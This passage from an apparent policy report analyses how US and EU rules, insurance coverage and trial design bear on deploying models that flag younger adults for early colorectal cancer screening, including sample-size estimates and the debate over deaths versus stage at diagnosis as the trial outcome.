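An early-onset model could be limited to advising doctors. For example, it could show a doctor that a 38-year-old's estimated risk is close to the average risk at age 46 and suggest discussing screening. Diagnoses and single laboratory results count as medical information. The FDA treats troponin readings repeated over 24 hours as a pattern, but a few haemoglobin results taken years apart look more like separate measurements, so this advisory model probably meets the first criterion.

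In one very similar FDA example, software that uses family history, earlier mammograms and *BRCA1* status to recommend that a doctor consider more frequent mammography is not a device, provided it also meets the fourth criterion. In another, software predicts future heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for that software, but it would if the software also used genetic data with no established relevance.

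Early-onset models use both kinds of input. Doctors accept family history as relevant to colorectal cancer, but they don't generally accept viral warts or postcode income as relevant. In *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the law firm Covington says the FDA has left open how it will treat tools built on novel data sources or proprietary algorithms.

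The fourth criterion is the hardest for a complex model to meet. The FDA gives the example of software, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. It counts as a device because the doctor cannot see which inputs it used, whether the training and validation data were independent, or which variables led to the recommendation. A model with thousands of input variables could easily fail for the same reasons. Showing SHAP values would help the doctor see which variables mattered, but the developer would also have to describe the validation results and tell the doctor when an input, such as the patient's body mass index, was missing.

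An advisory version of Cleveland Clinic's score, which uses body mass index, smoking and family history, would therefore probably not count as a medical device, although an opaque model giving the same advice probably would.

Software that acts on its own, such as by booking a colonoscopy for the 38-year-old or removing a low-scoring 46-year-old from the invitation list, is a device because it replaces the doctor's judgement and nobody reviews the basis for the decision before it takes effect. The FDA makes an allowance for software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, but here each patient has more than one appropriate option. Software that advises patients directly is also a device, because the exclusion covers only tools for professionals.

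The guidance is not binding, and the FDA could change it again quickly. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call it unusual that the agency made such substantial revisions without seeking public comment. Falling outside the definition also does not show that software is good, because the FDA does not check such software and leaves that to the hospital.

### The federal rule on discrimination

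Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. One of its regulations, section 92.210 in the eCFR (the online code of federal rules), prohibits hospitals from discriminating through their use of "patient care decision support tools". Hospitals must also make reasonable efforts to identify any of these tools whose inputs measure one of the protected characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one they identify.

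The rule covers screening and risk prediction tools, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Patients gain protections against discrimination telehealth and AI*. It applies to paper flowcharts as well as software, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, so a hospital can't avoid it by using a printed points score. Most early-onset models use age or sex. The rule does not ban those inputs, but it requires the hospital to look for unfair effects. Postcode income does not measure race directly, so using it would not trigger the duty to identify the tool, but the general ban on discrimination would still apply.

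Section 92.210 remains in force. Hospitals had to comply by 1 May 2025, although the American College of Radiology warned at the time that HHS's plans for enforcement had become unclear. A federal court later struck out parts of the same regulations, but only where they extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. Section 92.210 is not among the parts listed in the Federal Register notice (2026).

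It is less clear whether the rule still protects patients from unintended bias. On 23 July 2026, HHS ended liability for "disparate impact" under Title VI, the 1964 law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that looks neutral harms one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. HHS will now treat statistical disparities only as possible evidence of intentional discrimination.

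Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination, and the means of enforcing it, from Title VI. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* describes the change as limited to Title VI, while Milbank Memorial Fund's *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI of the 1964 Civil Rights* argues that Section 1557 also follows a disparate-impact approach. Lawyers could therefore disagree about whether a hospital breaks the law if its model unintentionally misses more cancers in Black patients, though HHS seems unlikely to pursue such a case.

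The July rule also removed a provision that let funded organisations give special consideration to race to reach underserved groups. Adding race to a model to correct an underestimate, as Zink and colleagues did, may now carry more legal risk. The medical reason to compare results between groups has not changed.

### The European Union

Under EU law, software that its manufacturer intends to predict disease in individual patients is a medical device, even if it shows a doctor the reasons for its predictions. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, and the class rises with the harm a wrong decision could do. An independent body must assess devices in class IIa or above before they are sold. Both the advisory and the automatic version would probably need this assessment, and withholding a test could justify a higher class because a missed cancer can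 be fatal. A hospital that builds a model for its own use can avoid some of these requirements, but only under certain conditions, such as that no equivalent product is on the market.

AI that needs such an assessment also counts as high-risk under the AI Act. Its developer must manage risks, use suitably representative data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. These duties do not apply yet because an amending law postponed them. That law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices and 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. The stand-alone group includes some systems that control access to essential public services, so the 2027 date might apply if a public screening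 programme used a model to grant or refuse invitations.

### What a flagged 38-year-old may have to pay

Most insurance plans in the United States must cover services graded A or B by the USPSTF at no cost to the patient (ASCP, *USPSTF Meeting Postponed a Third Time*, 2026). Screening at ages 45 to 49 has a B grade, so a 46-year-old at average risk can usually have it free. No equivalent requirement applies to a 38-year-old, even one with a high model score, because the recommendation depends on age.

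The insurer could refuse to pay for the 38-year-old's colonoscopy, or cover it as ordinary care. Suppose the price is $2,000, and the patient has $1,500 left to pay under the plan's deductible and owes 20% of anything above it. The patient would pay $1,600 if the insurer covered the colonoscopy and the full $2,000 if it refused. FIT is much cheaper, but a positive result leads to the same colonoscopy bill. Federal guidance makes that follow-up colonoscopy free only for people included in the screening recommendation.

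Symptoms or a family history would change the patient's insurance coverage. Insurers usually treat a colonoscopy for rectal bleeding as diagnostic, so they are likely to cover it, but the patient may still owe part of the cost. If a parent has had colorectal cancer, existing guidelines may support early screening, and the patient's cost depends on the plan and the state.

If patients have to pay, wealthier patients will be more likely to act on a high score. A health system that wants a fair test of a model should therefore cover the cost, at least during a trial.

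A lasting solution would be for the USPSTF to issue a grade for screening people whose risk score exceeds a stated level. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States Preventive Services Task Force*, anyone can nominate a topic for the panel to review, and new evidence can prompt it to revisit an existing recommendation. But the panel resumed work only in November 2026, after a long gap, and it is open to political influence. According to Reuters' *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members to key health* (2026), the Supreme Court has affirmed the health secretary's authority over the panel, and Kennedy removed its chair and vice chair in May.

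### The order in which to gather evidence

The usual proposal for tools of this kind has five steps, arranged so that a bad model fails before it can affect many patients:

1. **External validation.** Researchers test the unchanged model on ordinary patients under 45 in other health systems, scoring everyone on a fixed date.
2. **Recalibration.** They adjust the predicted risks to local rates and check the result in new patients.
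3. **Silent running.** The hospital scores current patients without showing anyone the results.
4. **A randomised trial.** Researchers offer early screening to a random half of the flagged people and compare what happens to the two halves.
5. **Monitoring.** The hospital keeps checking accuracy, completed tests and waiting times for as long as it uses the model.

Geisinger skipped the randomised trial, which matters much more for some uses than for others. An alert about untreated anaemia prompts an investigation that doctors already recommend, so a small trial of whether the alert speeds up diagnosis may be enough. Changing a healthy person's screening age needs stronger evidence.

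### How large would a trial have to be?

For a trial with equal groups, a standard formula gives the number of people needed in each one:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the risk of the outcome without early screening and p₂ is the risk with it. The figure 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level.

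Suppose the trial enrols people in their early forties flagged by a model like Sun and colleagues' three-year model, which flags about 9% of the people it scores. If their cancer risk is 58 per 100,000 a year, 580 per 100,000 would be diagnosed over 10 years. Among Americans under 50, there are about 16 colorectal cancer deaths for every 100 diagnoses, which suggests about 93 deaths per 100,000. Suppose also that offering early screening reduces both diagnoses and deaths by 25%, which is optimistic because some people will decline it.

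| Main outcome over 10 years | Expected per 100,000 flagged people without early screening | Flagged people needed | People to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from colorectal cancer | 93 | 474,000 | 5.3 million |
| Cancer that has reached distant organs | 157 | 280,000 | 3.1 million |
| Cancer that has spread beyond where it began | 435 | 101,000 | 1.1 million |

These are rough estimates. Risk rises with age, which would make the trial smaller, but the comparison group would become eligible for ordinary screening at 45, which would make it larger. If early screening reduced deaths by 15% instead of 25%, the trial would need nearly three times as many people.

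A trial that randomised everyone, instead of only those flagged, would have to be far larger. The model finds only about 26% of cancers, so a 25% reduction among flagged people would be 6.5% overall. At 20 cancers per 100,000 people a year, a trial measuring deaths would need about 22 million people, roughly the number of Americans aged 40 to 44.

### Deaths or stage at diagnosis?

People who want trials to count deaths argue that earlier diagnosis matters only as a means of preventing them. In UKCTOCS, a British trial of ovarian cancer screening in more than 200,000 women, one screening method reduced stage IV cancers by about a quarter but did not significantly reduce deaths. In 2024, Feng and colleagues compared reductions in late-stage cancer with reductions in deaths across 41 cancer screening trials. For colorectal cancer, the correlation between the two was only 0.39.

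Stage can also mislead if researchers report it as a percentage. Suppose 75 of 100 cancers in an unscreened group have spread. Screening an identical group finds the same 100 cancers at the same stages, plus 50 harmless early ones. The share that has spread falls from 75% to 50%, but 75 people still have cancer that has spread.

Those who would accept cancer stage at diagnosis as the outcome reply that a trial measuring deaths would be too large and too slow. After a decade of follow-up, the model would be obsolete and the health records it uses would have changed. They argue that trials in older adults have already shown that colorectal screening prevents deaths, so researchers only need to test whether the model finds younger people with enough to gain from it. They can also point out that the USPSTF used simulations to lower the starting age to 45, without a trial in people aged 45 to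 49. Requiring a trial measuring deaths would therefore hold the model to a higher standard than the rule it is meant to improve.

That comparison is only partly fair. Lowering the screening age from 50 to 45 extended screening to slightly younger people with similar incidence. A model selects people by a mix of traits, some of which may be signs of cancers that are already advanced. People selected for those signs might benefit less from screening than an average 50-year-old does.

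A reasonable compromise for a trial of early invitations is to count advanced cancers per person randomised, not as a share of diagnoses, and to keep following everyone through cancer and death registries. Even this trial would need about 100,000 people flagged by the model, so several health systems would have to take part. A trial that counted only the polyps and cancers found could be much smaller, but it would almost certainly favour early screening, because doctors find more growths in people who have a colonoscopy than in people who don't.

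A trial that delays screening past age 45 for people with low scores would have to show non-inferiority, as WISDOM did. It would also need a much smaller margin for extra advanced cancers and a separate result for the people whose screening was delayed.
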